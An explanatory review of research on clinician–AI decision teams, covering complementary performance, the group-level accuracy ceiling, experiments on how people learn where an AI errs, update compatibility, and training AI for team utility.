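# Clinician–AI Team Performance and the Learning of AI Errors Across Patient Groups

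## What it means for a clinician and an AI to outperform either alone

Hospitals and clinics increasingly use AI systems that recommend a diagnosis or a course of action and leave the decision to a clinician. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether to place a patient in a special but costly outpatient programme. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, predicts from the patient's record whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days and recommends for or against the programme. The doctor then accepts or overrides the recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses a case of this kind to illustrate AI-advised decisions, in which a human sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final choice. The team is the doctor deciding with the AI's advice, and its accuracy is the accuracy of the doctor's final decisions.

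A clinician–AI team often performs worse than its better member would alone. When the AI is more accurate than the clinician, a clinician using it can still be less accurate than the AI alone, because the clinician overrides it when it is right.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can do harm. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of malignancy. If the doctor accepts the flag and it is wrong, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it and it is right, the patient's cancer treatment starts late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

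Over-reliance and under-reliance must be measured carefully, because a doctor who ends up agreeing with the AI may already have held the same view. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 46 people to classify fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Under this stricter definition, reliance can be measured only when the person's first answer differs from the AI's. A person over-relies by dropping a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one, and under-relies by keeping a wrong first answer when the AI's is correct.

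To avoid both mistakes, the doctor has to know which recommendations to doubt. An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. This is different from its decision boundary, which for the readmission classifier separates the patients it flags from those it doesn't, since it can be wrong about patients in either group. If the classifier were wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and nobody else, that description would give the whole error boundary. The doctor's mental model of the AI is the doctor's belief about which cases it gets right. Psychologists also use "mental model" for a person's idea of how a machine works inside, but a doctor can know when to distrust the AI without understanding how it works.

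The mental model seldom matches the real error boundary exactly. Bansal and colleagues note that people see a limited number of cases, have limited memory, and may not describe a case in the terms the software uses. For example, the doctor may know that a patient doesn't take her medication, which the electronic record omits, while the AI may have the latest trends in her physiological measurements. The doctor can learn from outcome feedback, which is information after the decision on whether the AI and the doctor were right. Bansal's group built a game to test how well people learn an error boundary when they get feedback after every decision, a very favourable setting for learning.

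Clinicians think about patients partly by group, and their mental model of an AI can work the same way. For example, they may expect a tool to be accurate for adults but poor for small children. A patient subgroup is a set of patients who share a feature, such as age, sex, skin tone or body weight, and for whom the AI's accuracy may differ from its average. An AI that is 90% accurate overall could be 95% accurate for most patients and 70% accurate for a minority, and a doctor couldn't tell this from the overall figure.

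### Better than the doctor, or better than both

People often confuse two standards for a successful team. Augmentation means that the team scores higher than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI. Complementary performance means that the team scores higher than either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call complementary performance "human-AI synergy" and explain why both standards are useful. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, a hospital may reasonably care only whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. But most people who see promise in combining humans and AI assume that the combination will beat both, since otherwise one could just use the better of the two.

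Whether human-AI combinations appear successful depends on what they are compared with. In the largest pooled analysis to date, covering 420 papers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that the combinations did better on average than humans alone but worse than the better of human or AI.

In 2009 Charles Friedman, a scholar of biomedical informatics (the study of how information and computing serve medicine and biology), published what he called the field's "fundamental theorem". *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) restates it as the claim that people do better with the help of an information resource than without it. Friedman repeated the idea in a later article, replacing the information resource with "information technology". Both versions compare a person who has help with the same person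 working without it. Neither considers how the computer would perform alone, so Friedman claimed only augmentation.

Later writers sometimes attribute a stronger claim to Friedman than he made. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) gives his theorem as "human+computer, when combined, will outperform either alone", which is complementary performance. It then treats the theorem as refuted by studies in which AI systems alone outperformed humans who had access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. Those studies count against the stronger claim but not against Friedman's, since a doctor using the AI may perform worse than the AI alone and still do better than without it.

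Payne and colleagues propose, as an explicit extension, the stronger claim that a "learning biomedical ecosystem" which continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone. The ecosystem consists of patients, clinicians, health agencies, insurers and AI systems, with feedback between them. Their article is a viewpoint and contains no new data. The claim is also hard to test as stated, because anyone could blame a failure to beat the AI alone on insufficient optimization.

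Even the modest version is a theorem only in name. Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected that it is an intuitive hypothesis that nobody can deduce, demonstrate or falsify, and that badly introduced computers can make work worse. They seem too harsh on falsifiability. Once somebody fixes a task and a measure of success, we can test whether people do better with a tool than without it, although the result for one tool doesn't settle the question for another.

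### How good the team could be

Whether complementary performance is even possible for a given doctor and a given AI depends on where each of them goes wrong. Suppose that group A makes up 80% of patients and group B the other 20%. The AI is right on 95% of cases in group A and on 70% in group B, which comes to 90% overall. The clinician is right on 85% in both. The best that this clinician can do by choosing whom to follow, group by group, is to follow the AI on A and rely on clinical judgement on B. In general, for a team that always follows whichever member is better in each group,

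ceiling = Σ (group's share of patients × the higher of the two accuracies in that group)

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. Here that is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93%, which beats both the AI and the clinician. Other ways of dividing the decisions do less well:

| Who decides | Group A (80% of patients) | Group B (20%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
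| AI alone | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Clinician overrides the AI on a random fifth of cases | 93% | 73% | 89% |
| AI on group A, clinician on group B | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| A different AI, equally good on both groups, alone | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The clinician who overrides at random shows augmentation without complementary performance: the team's 89% accuracy is four points better than the clinician alone and one point worse than the AI. No other fixed rate of overriding would beat the AI. If the clinician gives the AI the same weight in every group, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's 90% and the clinician's 85%, so it cannot exceed 90%. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove this for any number of groups in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. They use losses (average errors, where lower is better) instead of accuracies, and assume that the team's loss within each group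 lies between the human's and the algorithm's.

The example also shows how good the clinician's mental model must be. Overriding the AI throughout group B gains 15 points on a fifth of patients, or 3 points overall. Overriding it throughout group A loses 10 points on four fifths of patients, or 8 points overall. So if the clinician overrides on a fraction *q* of group B and a fraction *r* of group A, without being able to tell good advice from bad within a group, then

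team accuracy = 90% + 3*q* − 8*r* percentage points.

The team beats the AI only if *r* is less than three eighths of *q*. If the clinician catches every patient in group B but also overrides the AI on 40% of group A, the team does worse than the AI alone. A clinician who catches half of group B has to keep unnecessary overrides in group A under 19%. Group A is large, so even a low rate of unnecessary overrides there adds up quickly.

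Donahue and colleagues give the general condition for a team to outperform both of its members. When the algorithm has the lower overall loss, the gap between the two members' losses, multiplied by the average weight the human places on their own judgement, must be smaller than the covariance between that weight and the algorithm's disadvantage across groups. Covariance measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The human must therefore rely more on their own judgement in groups where the algorithm does unusually badly, and by enough to offset the harm from relying on themselves where the algorithm does better.

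The AI in the last row of the table is 92% accurate on both groups. It is more accurate overall than the uneven AI, so anyone choosing between them by test-set accuracy would pick it, but adding this clinician cannot improve its accuracy. Donahue and colleagues prove that complementary performance is impossible whenever one member is at least as good as the other in every group, because the ceiling is then that member's own accuracy. The ceiling is 92% with this AI and 93% with the less accurate one, so an AI's accuracy does not determine the team's accuracy.

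Only a clinician who knows about group B gets the one-point advantage from the uneven AI, so uneven AIs are not better partners in general. To exceed 92% with the uneven AI, a clinician who never overrides it on group A must override it on more than two thirds of group B, and one who overrides it on all of group B must override it on less than an eighth of group A. A clinician who cannot do this would do better to follow the 92% AI every time.

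A high AI error rate on a group of patients is a reason to override the AI only if the clinician does better on those patients. In the example, the AI errs six times as often on group B as on group A, and overriding it on group B helps because the clinician is right 85% of the time there, against the AI's 70%. If the clinician were right on just 65% of group B, the AI's error rate would be the same, but every override there would lower the expected accuracy, and the ceiling would fall to the AI's own 90%. This could easily happen where the cases themselves are difficult. Blurred or low-resolution images, for instance, may be hard for both the doctor and the software. Clinicians who are warned that an AI performs poorly on some kind of patient therefore also need to know how well they perform on the same patients without it, and few doctors have that figure.

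Donahue and colleagues illustrate the same points with invented figures for a doctor grading disease severity from 0 to 5. The records come in two equally common types. On average, the doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm alone by 0.5.

In the first two scenarios, the doctor's error is 1 grade on type 1 and 0.5 on type 2, while the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65. A doctor who gives personal judgement 90% of the weight for type 1 and 10% for type 2 relies more on the less accurate member for each type, and the team's error is 0.79, worse than either member's. Changing those weights to 25% and 75% reduces the team's error to 0.53, nearly as low as the algorithm's. The third scenario keeps these new weights and both members' overall averages but widens the gap between their errors on each type, with 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctor and 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm. The team's error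 falls to 0.45, lower than either member's. The team improves because the same weights reduce error more when the two members differ more, not because the doctor has become better at using the algorithm.

In that third scenario, the team does worse than the doctor alone on type 2 records, where it is off by 0.46 grades instead of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues show that something like this is unavoidable, because no team with complementary performance can improve on the unaided human in every group. Suppose a team did. Its loss always lies between the losses of its two members, so the algorithm would also have to be better than the human in every group, and the team could not then beat the algorithm. In the 93% case above, group B stays at 85% because the sorting is perfect, and with any less accurate sorting its patients would be worse off than with the doctor alone.

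### Knowledge of the single case

The ceiling of 93% assumes that the clinician sorts patients only by group. A clinician who could recognise some of the AI's individual mistakes within group A, or some of its successes within group B, could exceed it. The formula still applies in principle, because one can divide patients into ever smaller groups until each holds a single kind of case. The share of cases that both members get wrong ultimately limits such a team.

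Doctors plausibly do have this sort of knowledge. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* compared physicians' antibiotic prescribing for suspected urinary tract infections with machine-learning predictions built on rich individual data. Physicians' informational advantage was largest for patients at intermediate predicted risk, and where physicians made most use of point-of-care diagnostic tests, whose results the algorithm did not have. The algorithm did better at low and high predicted risk. The paper proposes a combined policy in which the algorithm would decide 47.2% of consultations and physicians the rest. It projects that this policy would cut antibiotic use by 8.1% without reducing the number of infected patients who receive treatment, and that only rules combining the two improve outcomes. These projections assume that physicians comply with the rule. The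 policy also assigns cases in advance, so doctors do not have to work out when to defer to the algorithm.

A team can also, in principle, beat the group ceiling if the doctor and AI exchange information, because the doctor may then arrive at a diagnosis that neither proposed at first. The ceiling depends on the assumption that the team's result lies between its members' results, which fails when this happens.

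### Whether complementary performance is the right goal

Not everyone accepts that a clinician and an AI should aim to outperform either alone. Donahue and colleagues focus their analysis on this goal, but say only that achieving it gives the strongest incentive to adopt a combined system, and that a team can succeed without it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, go further and argue that it is not a suitable gold standard on its own.

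They argue in part that complementary performance lacks a theory explaining how the two sets of judgements combine into a better one. They also note that nobody can establish it until the right answers are known, so a doctor with a patient in the room cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI. It is also relative, because an unskilled human and a poor AI can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. Nor does it account for the time and resources the gain requires. They imagine a forensic examiner who works with a speaker-recognition tool and nearly always agrees with it. The pair do slightly better than either alone, but every extra round of checking takes up scarce expert time and delays court cases, so the laboratory has good reason not to pursue the gain.

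Ferrario and colleagues base their remedy on reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient who hears a diagnosis from a doctor using an AI wants to know whether that way of reaching diagnoses is reliable. A record of complementary performance is evidence that it is, along with validation studies, staff training and monitoring after updates. But complementary performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. For example, a doctor who always deferred to an AI that never erred would be part of a perfectly reliable process, even though no team could outperform that AI. They therefore advise regulators against making complementary performance a legal requirement, because they fear developers would optimize a yes-or-no score and neglect the other evidence.

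The objections are stronger against treating the score as the final goal than against making the comparison at all. A hospital that never measures the AI alone cannot find out that its doctors are losing accuracy by overriding it. For patient subgroups, the most serious objection is Ferrario and colleagues' finding that overall gains can hide failures in particular groups. In the worked example, if the clinician never overrides the AI on group A and overrides it on 80% of group B, the team reaches 92.4% and beats both the clinician and the AI. But group B, at 82%, would have been better off with the clinician alone. Detecting this requires separate figures for the clinician, the AI and the team in each group.

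## A game that tested whether people learn when an AI errs

A clinician has to learn where the AI goes wrong before dividing patients in the way that complementary performance requires. This learning is hard to study in a hospital, where doctors differ in skill and researchers don't control the AI's mistakes. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used a computer game in which they controlled the AI's mistakes and no player had relevant expertise.

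### The rules and the pay

The game imitates an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes come past one at a time, and the player labels each one defective or not defective. An AI called Marvin recommends a label. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always produces the right label and represents doing the work without the AI. The player then immediately receives feedback and pay.

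The game assigns defects at random, so players cannot learn to spot them. But Marvin's mistakes follow a rule about features the player can see. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. A player's score therefore depends on how well they have learned Marvin's error boundary.

Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty large to imitate decisions where mistakes are costly. If Marvin is right with probability *p* on some kind of object, accepting its advice on that kind earns on average

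4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 80%. One bad acceptance cancels four good ones.

No team can be more accurate than the human alone in this game, because the compute button is never wrong, but a team can earn more than either member. Suppose Marvin errs on exactly one object in five. A player who always computes earns nothing, as does one who always accepts, on average. A player who knows which objects Marvin gets wrong can compute on those and accept on the rest, which earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. The game therefore measures how much work a person can safely hand over to the AI.

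Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. They excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, leaving about 19 per version. This probably also removed some people who tried but never worked out the rule, so the results likely overstate how well people learn.

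### What makes an error boundary hard to learn

The study varied two properties of the error boundary and one of the task. The first boundary property, parsimony, is how simply one can describe the boundary. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and about younger patients with low blood pressure. That boundary has two parts joined by "or", and each part has two conditions joined by "and". A model that was wrong only about younger patients with low blood pressure would have a more parsimonious boundary, with only one part.

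Stochasticity is how far the errors depart from a consistent rule. If a readmission classifier is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else, its error boundary isn't stochastic. If it is right about 10% of those young patients, the boundary is more stochastic, and a doctor who knows the rule will sometimes override correct advice.

Such exceptions can arise because developers often prefer a simple model that handles new cases well, even though it may get some cases near its decision boundary wrong. The outcome may also depend on things that nobody recorded. And because the doctor and the AI may have different information, the AI can be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to the doctor.

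Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more rules that could explain the same mistakes. If every feature takes two values, three features allow 12 different rules with two conditions, and ten features allow 180. A hospital dataset that Bansal's group used in later work has 714 features, which would allow over a million rules.

To test stochasticity, Bansal and colleagues compared four versions of the game. In three of them, Marvin errs only on objects that fit the rule, so the errors are one-sided. In the fourth, errors are two-sided: Marvin also gets 15% of the other objects wrong. The payoffs give the following averages for accepting its advice:

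| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on all other objects | Average pay for accepting, objects that fit | Average pay for accepting, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

The best strategy is the same in every version: compute on objects that fit the rule and accept on the others.

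### What the workers learned

People learned the rule when it was clean. Bansal and colleagues tracked each worker's regret, the gap between what the worker earned and what someone who knew the rule would have earned. Average regret shrank over the rounds. Bansal's doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), reports that regret fell to zero for most workers, and that workers whose mental model was wrong or who were unsure of the rule had the lowest scores.

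Each object had three visible features, and Marvin erred on small circles. One worker learned this gradually. After losing money on a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. She lost money on those several times before she began overriding it on them too. Then she accepted its advice on a small red circle and lost again. After that, she treated small circles alike, whatever their colour, and played perfectly. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

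Bansal and colleagues describe her early belief as over-fitted, because it left out some of the cases that Marvin got wrong. A person can also over-generalise, for example by distrusting Marvin on all small shapes. The worker lost 16 cents for each small blue circle she wrongly accepted, while someone who distrusted all small shapes would miss out on 4 cents for every small square. An over-fitted belief therefore costs more per mistake, but each loss is also a clear signal that something is wrong. This worker needed several such signals to learn a rule with two conditions, in a game with only three features and no exceptions.

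Workers earned lower scores when the error boundary was less parsimonious, meaning that Marvin's errors covered two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

Adding conditions to a single rule had the opposite effect. For a given number of features, workers scored higher when more conditions had to hold for Marvin to err, even though such a rule takes longer to describe. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A narrower rule usually covers fewer objects, so workers see fewer bad recommendations and more good ones. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that workers learned the longer rules better.

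Exceptions to the rule mattered most when they were two-sided. With one-sided errors, the share of workers who chose the best action rose over time to 100%, although more randomness made learning harder. With two-sided errors, that share stayed close to 50% and barely improved. Someone who knew the rule could have done far better, because accepting when the rule didn't apply and computing when it did was the right choice in 85% of rounds, even in hindsight.

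Two-sided errors are hard to learn partly because Marvin also makes mistakes on objects that don't fit the rule. Suppose one object in five fits it. In 100 objects, Marvin would make about 17 mistakes on the 20 that fit and 12 on the 80 that don't, so a worker who treated every mistake as a clue would be misled by 12 of the 29. With one-sided errors, every mistake is on an object that fits the rule, and the worker only has to find out what the mistakes have in common.

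The two-sided version also gives people less reason to learn the rule. Accepting when an object doesn't fit the rule earns 1 cent on average instead of 4. One object in five fits the rule, so someone who knows it earns 0.8 cents per object instead of 3.2. A worker who pressed compute every time would lose little. Part of the failure to learn may therefore have been a sensible response to low stakes, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from difficulty in finding the rule.

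Bansal and colleagues also report signs of distrust in the one-sided version, where Marvin errs on 70% of the objects that fit the rule. In a number of rounds when Marvin was right, fewer than half of the workers accepted its advice. This is weaker evidence of poor learning than it seems, because a worker who knows the rule should still compute on every object that fits it. Marvin is right about 30% of those objects, so accepting its advice on them loses 10 cents on average.

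Based on these results, Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider more than accuracy when choosing a model. Between two models of similar accuracy, they would pick the one whose errors are less random, and they would accept a slightly less accurate model if the team's performance improved by more than the AI's fell. They add that a tool that records and summarises the AI's past errors might help users handle a more complicated boundary. Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

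### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned an AI's error boundary may have to relearn it when the software changes. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the same group showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who has used a 95% accurate readmission classifier for a year and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may follow bad advice for some of these patients.

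To test this, Bansal and colleagues had workers play 150 rounds of the Marvin game. Marvin started out 80% accurate, and an update halfway through raised its accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to err on objects it had previously got right. Another group got an update that left the error boundary unchanged, and a comparison group got no update.

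Compatible updates raised team performance. Workers who received the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn the error boundary.

The payoffs explain why a five-point gain in accuracy did not make up for this. Suppose Marvin's errors follow a clean rule both before and after the update, and the old and new errors don't overlap. Before the update, a worker who knows the rule earns 3.2 cents per object. A worker who keeps using the old rule after the update still accepts Marvin's answer on 80 of every 100 objects, but 15 of those answers are now wrong. The worker therefore earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents per 100 objects, or 0.2 cents each. After learning the new rule, the worker earns 3.4 cents per object.

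The better AI is thus worth an extra 0.2 cents per object to someone who fully understands it, while using the old rule costs 3 cents per object. The update therefore has to stay in place for 16 times as long as the relearning takes before the worker gains overall. With 75 rounds left, the worker would have to learn the new rule in fewer than five, and Marvin makes less than one new mistake on average in five rounds. A more accurate AI can still pay off over a long enough period, but not if developers keep changing which cases it gets wrong.

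Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility by taking the cases the old version got right and calculating the share that the new version also gets right. The incompatible update in the arithmetic above would score 81%, since Marvin still gets right 65 of the 80 cases it got right before.

They found much lower compatibility scores for real classifiers. They trained one version of each classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, for tasks that involved predicting deaths in hospital, new offences by convicted people and failure to repay loans. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model that predicted deaths in hospital. The new version was better at ranking patients by risk, but it misclassified 60% of the cases that the old version had got right. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a drastic change, so these figures may overstate the disruption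 from a routine update. They do show that standard training doesn't protect accuracy in the cases where users have learned to rely on the classifier.

The group's remedy is a new training objective that adds an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right. Developers can adjust the size of this penalty. In tests on the same three tasks, a small penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making them highly compatible reduced accuracy noticeably. A later paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapts the method to individual users, who may have learned to trust the AI on different cases.

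Developers could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this would always work, because updates may come often, may affect many cases, and may be impossible to summarise in terms people understand.

### How the game differs from a clinic

The game leaves out medical skill, which helps isolate how people learn an error boundary but also removes much of what doctors do with an AI's advice. A doctor may see that a scan is blurred or that the AI has overlooked an old fracture, and reject its advice without having learned any rule about its errors. Marvin's partners had no such evidence, so the game may underestimate how well experts catch individual mistakes.

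The compute button makes the game easier than medicine, because a worker who distrusts Marvin can always get the right answer, while a doctor who overrides an AI may be wrong. This difference affects how accurate the AI must be for its advice to be worth accepting. If compute were right only 90% of the time, and a wrong answer from it cost 20 cents (the same gap between right and wrong as when the worker accepts), computing would lose 2 cents on average. Accepting would then be better whenever Marvin was right more than 70% of the time, instead of 80%. For a doctor, this threshold can differ between patient groups because the doctor's own accuracy differs too.

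The feedback is also much faster than doctors usually get. A doctor using the readmission classifier would have to wait 30 days for the result. A more recent experiment, *Learning to Trust* (2026), also gave people immediate feedback and found that repeated feedback can teach them to adjust for an AI whose stated confidence is misleading. According to the paper, this would probably be harder with late feedback or none. Clinicians trying to learn which patient groups an AI gets wrong face the same difficulty and have fewer cases to learn from.

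Finally, workers could only accept Marvin's answer or replace it, but doctors can also combine an AI's advice with their own opinion, which allows a different kind of mistake. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), a press release about a study at MIT, a capable AI can make a team less accurate if the person doesn't realise that its advice repeats something they already know.

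People failed to learn a rule with two-sided errors even with immediate feedback and few features, which suggests that doctors who rely on experience alone would struggle with similar errors. People's success in learning clean rules is weaker evidence about medicine, where an AI's errors are unlikely to follow such rules.

### Training an AI for the team

If users cope better with some patterns of error than with others, developers could train an AI to suit its users. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* for a simple kind of team, in which the AI recommends an answer and states its confidence. The user accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough and otherwise solves the case alone.

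They measure the team's success by its utility, which is the value of its decisions minus the cost of the human's effort. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the case alone costs an extra λ in time and effort, and a user who does so is right with probability *a*. If the AI's stated confidence is accurate, a rational user accepts its answer when

confidence ≥ *a* − λ / (1 + β).

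In the main tests, the user is always right when working alone (*a* = 1), a wrong decision loses 1 point (β = 1), and solving a case alone loses half a point (λ = 0.5). The user therefore accepts any recommendation with a confidence of at least 75%. Someone who never used the AI would earn 0.5 points per case.

Ordinary training rewards the AI for giving a high probability to the right answer on every case. Training for team utility doesn't count the AI's performance on cases where its confidence is below the threshold, because the user will solve those. It therefore favors an AI that is confident and correct on more cases, even if it does worse on the cases it leaves to the user.

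For example, one AI might be confident about 40 cases in 100 and get them all right, and also be right about 42 of the other 60, which makes it 82% accurate. The user accepts the 40 confident recommendations and solves the other 60 cases alone, which earns 40 + 30 = 70 points. A second AI is confident and right about 60 cases but gets only 20 of the other 40 right, so it is 80% accurate. With this AI, the user solves only 40 cases alone, and the team earns 60 + 20 = 80 points. The team scores higher with the less accurate AI because the user has fewer cases to solve alone.

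Bansal and colleagues tested the method on four real datasets and two artificial ones. They report two measures of the team's success. Actual payoff counts what the team earns from each decision. Expected utility, the measure they used in training, also depends on how much probability the AI gave to the right answer. The results for the simpler of their two types of model on the real datasets were as follows, with ordinary training before the arrow and team training after it:

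| Task | AI accuracy | Expected utility | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Credit risk (US data) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German data) | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| New offences | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

Expected utility rose on three of the four tasks, most of all for deaths in hospital, where the AI's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. But the actual payoff fell on all four, as it did with the other type of model, a small neural network. The clearest success came from an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, where the simpler model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3% and the actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

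On the US credit data, the AI learned to be uncertain about every case, so the user solved everything alone and both measures ended at exactly 0.5. With the ordinary AI, the team's actual payoff was 0.575, more than the human would have earned alone. This counts against Bansal and colleagues' reading of the result as a sign that some tasks may be better without AI advice.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict to a known problem in machine learning, in which improving the quantity used in training doesn't improve the one that matters. At least part of the conflict comes from how they calculate expected utility. Suppose the AI is 80% confident about a set of cases and is right about 80% of them. A user who accepts its advice gains 1 point on 80% of the cases and loses 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.6. In the expected utility calculation, each right answer counts as 0.6 and each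 wrong one as −0.6, for an average of 0.36. Solving the cases alone would earn the user 0.5, so accepting the advice is better, but the training measure ranks it lower. Training can therefore lower the AI's confidence in cases where its advice would have helped.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether better classifiers existed by reducing each dataset to two features and searching exhaustively for the classifier with the highest actual payoff. On new cases from the four real datasets, the payoff rose by at most 0.007, and on two of them it fell slightly. This supports the idea that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, but the advantage was tiny outside the artificial examples.

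The gains in expected utility also depended on the user's accuracy and the penalty for a wrong decision. For deaths in hospital, the gain roughly doubled, from 0.066 to 0.127, when the user was right 80% of the time instead of always. The gain disappeared when the penalty was 5 points instead of 1, because the user would then accept only recommendations with at least about 92% confidence. Most of the other datasets showed the same tendency, but on the German credit data the gain grew as the penalty increased.

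No people took part in these tests. Bansal and colleagues assumed that users take the AI's confidence at face value and follow the threshold exactly, and they warn that accepting confident advice without further thought could be dangerous in practice. They also assumed that the user is equally accurate on every case, so an AI trained this way could still be confident about patients whom a clinician would have judged more accurately.

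## Text-reading experiments and pooled results on whether teams beat their better member

Those tests used simulated users. In their next study, Bansal's group recruited real people to test whether teams do better when the AI explains its recommendations. For example, an AI that judges whether a review is positive might highlight the words that most influenced its answer. If those words look like poor evidence, the user has a reason to reject the advice.

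Many researchers had already credited explanations with making teams more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight such studies and checked how well the AI had done alone. In the seven that gave figures, the AI alone had beaten the team. In the eighth, on a quiz game, the researchers reported only that the AI outperformed top players. Three of the studies had these results:

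| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicting house prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

AUC is the chance of ranking a random patient who has the problem above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

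People in these studies did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done even better by accepting every recommendation and ignoring the explanations. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) likewise write that, in general, a person can improve by always following the advice of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

### An AI as accurate as its users

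Bansal and colleagues suspected that these studies had left little room for complementary performance because the AI was much more accurate than its users. They therefore designed an experiment in which the two were about equally accurate. The three tasks were judging whether a beer review was mostly positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

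The researchers first measured people's accuracy alone, which was 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on LSAT questions. They then picked 50 reviews of each kind so that the AI's accuracy was about 84%, leaving out reviews whose correct label was unclear. The AI scored 65% on the 20 LSAT questions.

They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk and, after screening, had about 100 in each version of each task. On the review tasks, people earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus a 50-cent bonus for scoring above 90% or a dollar for above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so copying it would not earn a bonus. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

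One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted the confidence scores on the reviews to match how often the AI was right, because the raw scores were unreliable.

On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. This was complementary performance, because they beat both the AI alone (84%) and people alone (82%). Every assisted group on all three tasks achieved it. Seeing the recommendation and confidence raised people's accuracy over working alone by a relative 20.1% on the LSAT questions but only 2.2% on book reviews.

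A simple use of the confidence score could account for the whole gain on beer reviews. The AI was correct on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. A person who accepted its advice on the confident half and judged the rest alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would get 24 + 0.82 × 25 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews right, or 89%. This is like following an AI on one group of patients and overriding it on another, except that the AI's confidence defines the groups. The calculation assumes that the reviews the AI was unsure about were no harder than average for people, which may not be true.

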